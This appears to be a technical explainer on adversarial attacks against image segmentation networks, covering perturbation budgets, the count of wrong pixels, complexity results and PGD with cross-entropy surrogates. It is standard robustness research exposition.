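# Adversarial attacks on image segmentation: choosing a bounded perturbation that mislabels as many pixels as possible

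## What may the attacker change, and what counts as success?

Semantic segmentation is the computer-vision task of giving every pixel of an image a class label, such as road, person or sky. A segmentation model returns a map of labels with the same height and width as the image, rather than the single label an image classifier returns. Developers use these maps in driving systems to find the road and the people on it, and in medical imaging to outline tumours. Segmentation models are deep neural networks, and like other such networks they can be fooled by many tiny, coordinated changes to the colours of an image. These changes can make the model mislabel most of the image, while a person sees little or no difference. The set of changes is called an adversarial perturbation, and a procedure for computing it is called an adversarial attack. Much of the research is about how to make as many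 pixel labels wrong as possible within a fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

Researchers began studying attacks on segmentation models in 2017, a few years after they found the same weakness in image classifiers. Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, removed pedestrians from a network's maps of street scenes while leaving the rest of each map almost unchanged. In the same month Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, tried to mislabel every pixel. Their attack cut one network's score on the field's main accuracy measure from 65.49% to 4.09%. When they randomly shuffled the same perturbations before adding them, the score stayed at 65.47%, so the damage came from the arrangement of the changes, not their size. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal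 Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, looked for a single perturbation that works on many images. In November Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, compared eight network architectures on two large datasets, to their knowledge the first rigorous evaluation of its kind. The early attacks were fairly weak, and according to Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, they led to a mistaken belief that segmentation models resist attack better than classifiers do.

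### From colours to a label map

An image with $H$ rows, $W$ columns and three colour channels has $N = H \cdot W$ pixels and $D = 3N$ colour values. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most papers divide by 255, so the values run from 0 to 1.

For each pixel the model computes one score per class. These raw scores are the logits, written $u_1, \dots, u_K$ for $K$ classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

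$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{u_j}}$$

A pixel's predicted label is the class with the largest probability, which is also the class with the largest logit. The predicted labels of all pixels form the predicted label map. Suppose the classes are road, pavement and car, and a pixel's logits are 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the model labels the pixel as road. If the pixel actually shows pavement, the label is wrong, and the true-class probability $p_y$, the probability the model gives to the correct class, is 0.24.

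Nearly every attack on segmentation uses $p_y$, the probability the model gives a pixel's true class, but $p_y$ only partly determines whether the pixel is labeled correctly. The label is certainly correct if $p_y$ is above one half, because no other class can have more, and certainly wrong if $p_y$ is below $1/K$, because some other class must have more. Between those values, the answer depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With 21 classes, this range runs from just under 5% to 50%.

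Two measures summarise a whole map. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. Intersection over union is calculated for each class as the number of pixels correctly given that class, divided by the number that belong to the class or received its label. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is the average over classes.

### The test images and the models

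Almost all of the experiments use three annotated image collections. Pascal VOC contains photographs from the internet, with 21 classes including background. Cityscapes contains road scenes from car-mounted cameras, at 2048 by 1024 pixels, with 19 classes. ADE20K contains many kinds of scenes, with 150 classes, and is the hardest of the three even without an attacker. Qu, Li and Wang (2023), in *A Certified Radius-Guided Attack Framework to Image Segmentation Models*, measured the same architecture's pixel accuracy as 94.4% on Pascal VOC, 95.0% on Cityscapes and 78.2% on ADE20K. Matyasko and colleagues still used these three collections in 2026.

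The same models recur in every results table. FCN, the fully convolutional network that Fischer and colleagues and Xie and colleagues attacked, predicts each pixel from a limited neighbourhood around it. DeepLab spaces its filters out to take in a wider area. PSPNet, which produced the three accuracies above, pools information over regions of several sizes. PSANet links every position in the image to every other, and HRNet keeps high-resolution features throughout the network. UPerNet and Segmenter use a separate image classifier as their feature extractor, or backbone. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) combine UPerNet with ConvNeXt, a convolutional backbone, and Segmenter with ViT, a transformer.

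Any of these can be trained on ordinary images (the standard version) or adversarially trained. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly attacks the model as it learns and trains it on the perturbed images, which makes it harder to fool.

### The budget

Write $x$ for the image, taken as a list of $D$ colour values, and $\delta$ for the perturbation, a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. A norm condenses the size of $\delta$ into one number, and the budget $\varepsilon$ (also the attack radius) is the largest value which that number may take. Most work on segmentation uses the $l_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value:

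$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$$

With an $l_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the attacker may move every colour value in the image up or down, each by at most 8 of the 255 levels. The permitted perturbations fill a box with $D$ dimensions. The $l_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length,

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \delta_i^2}$$

and it limits a total, which the attacker may spread thinly or spend in a few places. Two other norms turn up now and then: $l_1$, the sum of the absolute changes, and $l_0$, the number of pixels changed at all.

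The perturbed image must also be a valid image. Croce and colleagues require every value of $x + \delta$ to lie between 0 and 1, so a colour value already at its maximum can only decrease. Xie and colleagues clipped out-of-range values at the end and saw little effect, because their perturbations were small.

Budgets in different norms look alike on paper and are easy to misread. Take a crop of 473 by 473 pixels, the size on which Croce and colleagues trained their Pascal VOC models. It has 671,187 colour values. If each of them moves by the full 8/255, the perturbation sits at a corner of the $l_\infty$ box, and its $l_2$ length is

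$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{671{,}187} \approx 25.7$$

on the 0 to 1 scale. Qu and colleagues use an $l_2$ budget of 1.5 by default, about one seventeenth of that length. Spread evenly over the crop, 1.5 buys a change of less than half a colour level per value. Yet the same 1.5 is enough to take two colour values all the way from 0 to 1 (the length is then about 1.41), which the 8/255 box forbids. So neither set of perturbations contains the other, and the number 1.5 is neither "more" nor "less" than 8/255 in any useful sense.

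The experiments bear this out. Qu and colleagues attacked one model per dataset under three budgets, one for each norm, with projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that repeatedly steps along the gradient of a substitute loss and returns to the budget. The pixel accuracies that remained were these:

| Dataset and model | No attack | $l_1$ budget 750 | $l_2$ budget 1.5 | $l_\infty$ budget 0.006 |
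|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, PSPNet | 94.4% | 37.7% | 39.7% | 30.5% |
| Cityscapes, HRNet | 95.2% | 63.0% | 58.1% | 26.1% |
| ADE20K, PSANet | 79.4% | 17.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |

The $l_\infty$ budget, about one and a half colour levels, does the most harm on Pascal VOC and Cityscapes and the least on ADE20K. The model, image and number of search steps all vary within the table, so we cannot tell which of them reverses the order. The reversal does rule out any fixed conversion between the norms.

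Researchers usually justify their choice of $\varepsilon$ on the grounds that the change should escape notice, but they disagree about when a change becomes noticeable. Xie and colleagues call perturbations of up to 10 levels imperceptible, and Fischer and colleagues describe one of 10 levels as hard to detect. Arnab and colleagues say changes become visible at about 4 levels. They tested values from a quarter of a level to 32 levels, where they stopped because the perturbation had become conspicuous. Even a quarter of a level caused errors in every model. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) adopts the common choice of 8/255 from earlier work. That value is best understood as a convention that keeps results comparable.

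In practice, the budget also depends on the model being attacked. Croce and colleagues attack a standard Pascal VOC model at 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255, and their own adversarially trained models at 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255. At the larger budgets, a standard model has almost no correct pixels left, so an experiment could hardly distinguish a good attack from a mediocre one. The smallest budget is only a quarter of the gap between neighbouring values in an 8-bit image file, so saving the image in such a file would round the perturbation away.

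### The objective

With these pieces in place, the attacker's problem fits on one line. Qu and colleagues state it as

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{c \in \mathcal{Y}} F_\theta(x+\delta)_{n,c} \neq y_n\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the model and $\theta$ its trained parameters, which the attacker cannot alter. $F_\theta(x+\delta)_{n,c}$ is the model's probability for class $c$ at pixel $n$ of the perturbed image, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of classes. The $\arg\max$ picks the class with the largest probability, which is the predicted label. The true label of pixel $n$ is $y_n$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of wrong pixels. The subscript $p$ specifies the norm. Dividing the sum by $N$ and subtracting the result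 from 1 gives pixel accuracy, so for a single image, maximising the number of wrong pixels is the same as minimising pixel accuracy.

An attack on a classifier has to change only one decision, but here a single $\delta$ has to change as many as it can of the 223,729 decisions in the 473 by 473 crop. These decisions are also linked, because modern segmentation models predict each pixel from a wide area around it. Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, changed the labels of cars and pedestrians by changing colours only in places away from them, in some cases over less than 1% of the image. PSPNet and PSANet were much more vulnerable to this than the older FCN. A change that helps to flip one pixel's label can therefore help or hinder flipping the label of another pixel far away.

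The objective does not specify what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit images and observe the output, which Qu and colleagues assume includes the class probabilities.

An attacker can also look for the smallest perturbation that pushes accuracy below a chosen level. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), which notes that robustness in segmentation "is not clearly defined", distinguishes this problem from finding the worst accuracy an attacker can cause with a fixed budget. Croce and colleagues discuss ALMA prox, an attack that seeks the smallest $l_\infty$ perturbation that mislabels 99% of an image's pixels. The two formulations can rank models differently, because a model might mislabel half its pixels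 under a tiny perturbation but reach 99% only under a large one. Such a model would look fragile at a small fixed budget but robust by the 99% standard.

### Wrong in what way, and compared with what?

The objective above describes an untargeted attack, in which any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack prescribes the wrong label. Fischer and colleagues used one to hide pedestrians. They assigned each person pixel the class of the nearest pixel that was not a person, and required every other pixel to keep its label. With a budget of about 10 levels, they changed over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the rest. This attack scores low on the wrong-pixel count because people fill a small part of most street scenes. For a car that has to brake, though, it may be more dangerous than a map that is wrong everywhere, which another part of the system might flag as an error.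 The count is a limited measure of danger because it treats all pixels as equally important.

A perturbation that forces a pixel to a prescribed wrong label also makes that pixel wrong, so the best untargeted attack yields at least as many wrong pixels as any targeted attack with the same budget. Yet Qu and colleagues report that, with an $l_2$ budget of 10 on Pascal VOC, a targeted version of their attack gave 95.3% of pixels a randomly chosen label, and an existing targeted method reached 96.5%. Their untargeted attack at that budget, apparently on the same model, left 13.7% of pixels correct, so only about 86% were wrong. The random label will have been the right one for some pixels, and the sets of test images may differ. Still, the gap suggests that the untargeted attack could have made many more pixels wrong within the same budget.

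Attacks also differ in which labels they compare the new prediction with. Qu and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Croce and colleagues count a pixel as wrong if its label differs from the true one. Fischer and colleagues compare with the model's prediction on the unperturbed image, because the aim is to fool the network relative to what it predicted. Nakka and Salzmann use only predicted labels. The attack *SegPAR* (2026) has access only to the output labels and may alter only a limited number of pixels. It maximises the share of pixels whose labels differ from the prediction on the unperturbed image, and true labels are used only in the final evaluation. This suits an attacker in practice, who has the model's output but no hand-made annotation.

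An attack's success can be measured by counting the pixels whose predicted label differs from the true label, or those whose predicted label differs from the model's prediction on the clean image. The first count starts above zero because the model already makes mistakes. The second starts at zero, but it includes pixels that the attack moves from a wrong label to the right one. If the clean prediction is wrong at $E$ pixels and the attack changes the predicted label at $M$ pixels, the perturbed prediction is wrong at between $M - E$ and $M + E$ pixels. For PSPNet on Pascal VOC, $E$ averages 5.6% of the pixels, so the two counts stay close. On ADE20K it averages 21.8%, and an attack that changed 90% of the predicted labels could leave a true pixel accuracy of anything from zero to almost 32%. True labels are the better reference for judging how accurate a model remains under attack, and the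 objective of Qu and colleagues uses them.

Ordinary segmentation work often leaves background pixels, which annotators put in no named class, out of both training and scoring. Croce and colleagues object that an attacker cannot realistically be expected to modify only the non-background pixels, so a model must be robust on all pixels. As stated, their argument is about where the perturbation falls. A stronger reason to count background pixels is that, if they are not scored, an attack that makes the model label background as an object registers as no damage.

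Training a model to predict background as an extra class barely changes its quality on the other classes. Croce and colleagues trained a standard UPerNet on ADE20K twice, once with the usual 150 classes and once with background as a 151st. Scored on the 150 classes alone, the models reached 80.4% and 80.2% pixel accuracy, with the same mIoU of 43.8%. When background pixels were included in the score, the 151-class model's accuracy fell to 75.5%, a drop of almost five points without any attack. Accuracies under attack from two papers are therefore comparable only if both treat the background alike.

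## Why can the number of wrong pixels not be maximised directly?

The number of wrong pixels is hard to maximise directly for two separate reasons, and papers on segmentation tend to mention one or the other. Qu and colleagues point to the indicator function in the objective, which is hard to optimise. It gives the attacker no gradient, though a smooth substitute can supply one. Croce and colleagues point to the number of pixels that have to flip at once. This creates conflicts between pixels, which would remain even if the attacker had a perfect gradient.

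### A count without a slope

A pixel's margin is the logit of its true class minus the largest of its other logits:

$$m(\delta) = u_y(x+\delta) - \max_{k \neq y} u_k(x+\delta)$$

A positive margin means a correct label and a negative margin a wrong one. Take a pixel whose margin depends on a single colour value, $m(\delta) = 1 - 2\delta$, and let the attacker choose any $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1. If a tie counts as correct, the pixel contributes this to the wrong-pixel count:

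$$\mathbf{1}[1 - 2\delta < 0] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \delta \le 1/2 \\ 1 & \text{if } \delta > 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The derivative of this step is zero everywhere except at $\delta = 1/2$, where the function jumps and has no derivative. Gradient ascent adds a multiple of the derivative to the current $\delta$, so an attacker who starts at 0 stays there, as does one who starts at 0.49, just below the jump. But the margin has a slope of $-2$ at every point, so its gradient always gives the right direction.

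Each pixel adds 1 to the count if it is mislabelled and 0 otherwise, so the count changes only when a pixel crosses a decision boundary. The gradient is zero everywhere except at these boundaries, which a perturbation will almost never hit exactly, so it gives no direction for improving the perturbation. Attackers therefore maximise a differentiable attack loss instead, or compare the count at many trial perturbations without using gradients.

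For a single pixel, the substitution is harmless in principle, because the $\delta$ that minimises the margin also makes the pixel wrong if any permitted $\delta$ can. This is no longer true with two pixels.

### Pixels that cannot be wrong together

Suppose a model knows only the classes road and pavement. One pixel shows road, another shows pavement, and a single colour value $\delta$ in $[-1, 1]$ raises the pavement logit relative to the road logit at both of them. Let the margins be

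$$m_1(\delta) = 1 - 2\delta, \qquad m_2(\delta) = 1 + 2\delta$$

Any $\delta$ above 1/2 makes the model label the road pixel as pavement, and any $\delta$ below $-1/2$ makes it label the pavement pixel as road. No $\delta$ does both, because the two margins always add up to 2 and so cannot both be negative. The maximum number of wrong pixels is therefore 1.

The gradients of the two margins are $-2$ and $+2$, so the gradient of their sum is zero at every $\delta$, even though an attacker could mislabel one pixel. A curved loss can avoid this cancellation by favouring one pixel over the other, but the attack still mislabels only one.

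The general relation follows in two lines. Write $w_n(\delta)$ for the indicator that pixel $n$ is wrong. For every permitted $\delta$, each $w_n(\delta)$ is at most the largest value it takes anywhere in the budget. Summing over the pixels, and then choosing the best $\delta$ on the left, gives

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n(\delta) \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max_{\delta} w_n(\delta)$$

The right-hand side is the number of pixels that the attacker could flip using a separate perturbation for each. The two sides are equal only if a single perturbation flips all of those pixels. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2.

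The gap can be far wider. Suppose the attacker chooses ten colour values $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_{10}$, each between $-1$ and 1, and there is one pixel for each of the 1,024 ways of choosing ten signs $s_1, \dots, s_{10}$. Let a pixel's margin be $9.5 - \sum_i s_i \delta_i$. Setting every $\delta_i$ equal to $s_i$ brings that pixel's margin to $-0.5$, so the attacker can flip any one of the 1,024 pixels. But a pixel is wrong only if every $s_i\delta_i$ exceeds 1/2, and any two pixels differ in at least one sign, so they cannot both be wrong. The maximum count is again 1. All the margins are linear, so the gap is not caused by curvature in the model.

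An image classifier has $N = 1$, so both sides of the inequality are the same and no conflict can arise. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) describes the difference in terms of constraints. Finding the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier is a problem with one constraint, while a full Cityscapes image has more than two million, one per pixel. Some classification attacks do not carry over to segmentation because they tune a single penalty weight for a single constraint.

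Their own attack, ALMA prox, aims to mislabel 99% of the pixels. It gives each pixel its own penalty and, as the search goes on, sets aside a growing share of the pixels, up to 1%, that seem hardest to flip. Otherwise the penalties on those pixels would keep rising and might enlarge the perturbation for little gain. An attack on a classifier doesn't have to choose which pixels to give up.

### What pixels share

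How much the attack on one pixel constrains the attack on another depends on their receptive fields, the parts of the image whose colours can affect each pixel's label. If two pixels' receptive fields do not overlap, no colour value can affect both labels. Under an $l_\infty$ budget, the attacker can then attack the two pixels separately without weakening either attack, because the budget limits each colour value independently.

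Even when each pixel's label depends only on its own colour value, an $l_2$ budget can allow an attack to flip either of two pixels but not both. Suppose the margins are $1 - \delta_1$ and $1 - \delta_2$, where $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel $i$'s colour value, and the budget is 1.2. Either pixel flips if its colour value increases by slightly more than 1. Flipping both takes a perturbation with an $l_2$ norm slightly above $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which exceeds the budget. Both changes would fit within an $l_\infty$ budget of 1.2.

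In recent models receptive fields overlap heavily, and in PSANet any colour value may affect any margin. These shared inputs can hurt the attacker, as the road and pavement pixels show, but they can also help. If those two pixels had margins $1 - 2\delta$ and $1 - 3\delta$, one change of slightly more than 1/2 would flip both. Neighbouring pixels on the same object have the same true class and nearly the same receptive field, so their margins may often fall together.

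A third class can also resolve a conflict, because an attacker who cannot swap road and pavement may be able to turn both into sky. Croce and colleagues illustrate this with targeted attacks that push a whole ADE20K image towards "sky" or "grass". At a budget of 2/255, the attack completely altered the label map of a standard model but barely changed that of their adversarially trained model.

Wide receptive fields also give the attacker more to work with at each pixel. Suppose a margin is linear, $m(\delta) = b - \sum_i a_i \delta_i$. The best $l_\infty$ attack on that pixel alone moves every colour value by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of $a_i$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$. The attacker can flip the pixel exactly when

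$$b < \varepsilon \sum_{i} |a_i|$$

(ignoring the limits of the valid colour range). Each further colour value with a nonzero $a_i$ adds to the sum, even if its own effect is tiny. This fits the success of Nakka and Salzmann's indirect attacks on PSPNet and PSANet. However, their experiment tested whether a perturbation can affect distant pixels, not how often mislabelling one pixel makes it harder to mislabel another when the attacker targets all of them.

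### Hard even for a linear model

For a linear model with two classes, the last inequality makes the right-hand side of the sum-of-maxima relation easy to compute, with one sum per pixel. The left-hand side is harder to compute. Pixel $n$ is wrong when $\sum_i a_{n,i}\delta_i > b_n$, which gives one linear inequality per pixel, and the attacker wants a single $\delta$ that satisfies as many of them as possible.

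Mathematicians call this the maximum feasible subsystem problem, and the standard study of its difficulty is Amaldi and Kann (1995), *The complexity and approximability of finding maximum feasible subsystems of linear relations*. The problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. According to Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter (2002), in *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs*, an efficient algorithm can always satisfy at least half as many inequalities as the optimum. Unless P = NP, however, no efficient algorithm can be tuned to come arbitrarily close to the optimum.

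The attacker's problem also has a budget, whose inequalities must all hold, but it is still NP-hard. The problem without a budget is NP-hard even when every $b_n$ is zero, which in an attack means that every pixel starts exactly on a decision boundary. In that case, shrinking a solution does not change which strict inequalities it satisfies, so any solution can be made to fit the budget.

The guarantee of one half does not carry over as easily to bounded perturbations. A simple argument for it is to pick almost any direction and consider two points, one very far along it and one very far the opposite way. Each inequality holds at one point or the other, so one of the points satisfies at least half of them. This argument fails under a budget, because the perturbation cannot go that far, and the 1,024 pixels above are an example of what can happen in that case.

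*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that, for a linear model in which every activation is the identity, checking whether a single input can meet a fixed list of linear requirements reduces to linear programming. Linear programs can be solved efficiently, so with two classes an attacker can quickly find out whether all pixels can be wrong together. If they cannot, the attacker has to choose which pixels to leave correctly labelled, and this choice makes the number of wrong pixels hard to maximise.

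Amaldi and colleagues study irreducible infeasible subsystems, which are sets of inequalities that cannot all hold at once but can if any one is removed. The attacker must give up at least one inequality from each such set. The road and pavement pixels form a set of two, but checking pairs does not find every conflict. Suppose three pixels are wrong when $\delta_1 > 1/2$, when $\delta_2 > 1/2$ and when $\delta_1 + \delta_2 < -1/4$, respectively. The attacker can make any two of them wrong, but not all three. The number of such sets can grow exponentially with the size of the system, so even listing them may be impractical.

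Limiting the attack to a few colour values does not make the problem much easier either. *The parameterized complexity of some geometric problems in unbounded dimension* (2009) proves that deciding whether $l$ of $n$ inequalities can hold together is W[1]-hard in the number of variables. Under a standard assumption, this means that no algorithm has a running time that is polynomial in the input size apart from a factor that depends only on the number of variables. An exhaustive search would visit every region into which the inequalities divide the space, and for ten colour values and the 223,729 pixels of a 473 by 473 crop, there can be about $10^{47}$ regions.

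The problem is harder with more than two classes, because a pixel can then be wrong in several ways. With four classes, even deciding whether all pixels can be wrong is NP-hard for a linear model. This is because the problem can encode 3-SAT, the classic NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, can all be true. One colour value represents each true-or-false variable, and one pixel per variable is wrong only if that value is above 1/2 or below $-1/2$. Each clause also has a pixel, which is wrong if any of the clause's three alternatives holds. All the pixels can be wrong at once exactly when all the clauses can be true.

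The problem may still be easy for a particular photograph and trained model, because NP-hardness concerns the worst instances as they grow. There is also reason to doubt that the hardness carries over to photographs, because an image has three colour values for every pixel. The pixel inequalities can conflict on their own only if the rows of coefficients $a_n$ are linearly dependent. In a two-class linear model with generic coefficients, the rows are independent, so the attacker could make every pixel wrong if there were no budget or colour range. Any conflicts then come from these limits on the perturbation. A worst-case model can still make the problem hard by giving most colour values almost no influence, but nobody has shown that trained models behave like that.

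Minimising the number of correct pixels has the same solution as maximising the number of wrong ones but is much harder to approximate, as Amaldi and colleagues note. *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* (1995) studies the minimisation version. Pixel accuracy counts correct pixels, so an attack that tries to lower it is solving this harder version. The choice of count also changes how results compare. On a standard Pascal VOC model at 1/255, an earlier attack left 17.2% of pixels correct and the ensemble of Croce and colleagues left 4.9%. The earlier attack therefore produced 87% as many wrong pixels as the ensemble but left three and a half times as many correct.

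### With ReLU networks, one pixel is enough

Real segmentation models are nonlinear. Many are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the on-or-off state of every ReLU were fixed, the network would be linear, but $n$ ReLUs allow up to $2^n$ combinations of states.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argue in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Verifying a property means deciding whether any input within given limits produces an output within given limits. An NP-complete problem is NP-hard, but a proposed solution is easy to check. Easy checking helps an attacker, because running the model once on a perturbed image gives the number of wrong pixels, and the true maximum is at least that high.

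Their proof of hardness encodes 3-SAT in a network, but the printed version contains a slip. To force each input $x$ close to 0 or 1, they require $\max(0, \epsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \epsilon)$ to lie between 0 and $\epsilon$, but the expression is 0 at $x = 1/2$, so that input is allowed too. The conclusion still holds. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) proves hardness for networks with just one layer and simple specifications, and *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) extends the result to networks that use only ReLUs.

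A construction in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, comes closest to the attacker's setting. It turns a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses into a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Over all inputs with values between 0 and 1, the largest output is

$$\frac{m - u^*}{3}$$

where $u^*$ is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. Those inputs are exactly the $l_\infty$ box of radius 1/2 around a mid-grey image. Now read the output, minus a threshold, as the lead of a wrong class over the right one at a single pixel. Whether the attacker can flip that pixel depends on how many clauses can be true together. The conflict that arose between pixels in the linear model now sits inside one pixel. Hence for ReLU networks the right-hand side of the sum-of-maxima relation is hard to compute exactly as well.

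The difficulty of such networks does not appear to depend on finely matched weights. Soltanalian adds random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$ where the original weights lie between $-1$ and 1. Even then, no exact verifier can have polynomial expected running time for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems efficiently. This result still concerns worst-case starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard.

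The problem can be easier in practice than in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs, because their solver could ignore many of the units. Segmentation models are much larger, so this success does not carry over to them.

An attack can sometimes find the maximum for a particular image, however hard the general problem is, because no perturbation can do better than making every pixel wrong. Rony and colleagues made more than 99% of the pixels in a Pascal VOC image wrong with a perturbation of only 0.67/255, so conflicts between pixels could have kept under 1% of them correct. Croce and colleagues attacked a PSPNet that earlier researchers had trained to resist attack, and at 8/255 no pixels remained correct, to the precision of their table.

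Their own adversarially trained Pascal VOC model still classified 71.7% of pixels correctly at the same budget. Some of those pixels may be impossible to flip, others may flip only if their neighbours stay correct, and the attack may have missed the rest. Distinguishing these cases would take an upper bound on the number of wrong pixels, which can come from a certificate but not from an attack.

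## How does a differentiable loss stand in for the count?

Most attacks on segmentation models replace the wrong-pixel count with cross-entropy, the loss that developers minimise when they train the model. For a single pixel it is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the true-class probability and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 when the model is certain of the right class, 0.69 when $p_y$ is one half, and 4.6 when $p_y$ is 1%. Write $p_n(\delta)$ for the true-class probability of pixel $n$ in the perturbed image. The attacker then maximises

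$$L_{\text{CE}}(\delta) = -\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_n(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Qu and colleagues replace their indicator function with this sum. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, divide the sum by the number of pixels, which does not change the best perturbation.

Summing the pixels' losses also reduces the computation needed for each step of the attack. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in neural networks, finds the derivative of one number, here the total loss, with respect to every colour value in a single backward pass. Computing a separate gradient for each pixel of a 473 by 473 crop would take 223,729 such passes per step.

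### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made projected gradient descent (PGD) the standard attack on image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write out the same procedure for segmentation in *SegPGD*. The attacker tries to increase the loss, which is the same as descending on its negative. With an $l_\infty$ or $l_2$ budget, the procedure is as follows.

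1. Choose a random starting perturbation within the budget. For $l_\infty$, draw every $\delta_i$ uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
2. Run the model on $x + \delta$, compute the attack loss, and backpropagate to get its gradient $g$ with respect to the colour values.
3. Take a step of size $\alpha$. For $l_\infty$, add $\alpha \, \text{sign}(g)$, which moves every colour value by the same amount, up or down. For $l_2$, add $\alpha \, g / \|g\|_2$.
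4. Project back to the budget. For $l_\infty$, cut each $\delta_i$ off at $\pm\varepsilon$. For $l_2$, if the perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$, shrink it to length $\varepsilon$ without changing its direction.
5. Cut the values of $x + \delta$ off at 0 and 1. The original image is valid, so this only ever moves a value back towards its original and cannot break the budget.

The attacker repeats steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times. Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255. A colour value that started at 100 is now at 107 and has a positive gradient. The step raises it to 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. Another value started at 250, is now at 254, and also has a positive gradient. The step raises it to 256, which is within the budget but above the maximum an image file can store, so it is set to 255.

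*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) derives the two kinds of step. Close to the current image the loss is nearly linear, so a small change $d$ raises it by about $\sum_i g_i d_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no colour value may move by more than $\alpha$, this sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. If the $l_2$ length of $d$ may not exceed $\alpha$, the best $d$ points along the gradient. A single sign step of size $\varepsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack.

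Both kinds of step discard the length of the gradient, so an attack can use either the sum or the mean of the pixels' losses. For a single pixel, many different losses also give exactly the same attack. For example, the gradient of the bounded loss $1 - p_y$ is $p_y$ times the gradient of $-\log p_y$, so the two point the same way and PGD takes identical steps, apart from rounding errors. Switching between these losses therefore gains nothing on an image classifier. With many pixels, $p_y$ differs from pixel to pixel, so the two losses' summed gradients point in different directions and the choice of loss matters.

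### What does a large loss prove?

The attacker can count the wrong pixels directly, so the loss matters only as a guide for the search. The attacker needs to know whether increasing the loss leads to a high count.

A wrong pixel has $p_y \le 1/2$, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A correct pixel's cross-entropy is at least 0. Adding up the pixels, with $w_n$ again the indicator that pixel $n$ is wrong, gives

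$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n(\delta) \;\le\; \frac{L_{\text{CE}}(\delta)}{\log 2}$$

This is useful to a developer. If the summed cross-entropy stays below $\log 2$ for every permitted perturbation, no attack within the budget can make even one pixel wrong. (The developer would have to know the true maximum of the loss. A low value reached by PGD does not prove it, since PGD may have missed a higher one.)

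The inequality only bounds the number of errors from above, so an attacker who raises the bound has no guarantee that the errors will rise. This is the main complaint about attacks on classifiers in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023). Robey and colleagues also claim that the bound can be arbitrarily large while the number of errors is zero, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim. For cross-entropy, that is true only if the number of classes can grow. With $K$ classes, a correctly labelled pixel has $p_y \ge 1/K$, so its cross-entropy is at most $\log K$, which is 3.04 for the 21 classes of Pascal VOC. If the cross-entropy summed over $N$ pixels exceeds $N \log K$, at least one pixel must therefore be wrong. Even a much larger sum doesn't prove that more than one is wrong, because the loss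 of a wrong pixel has no upper limit and a single pixel could account for the whole excess.

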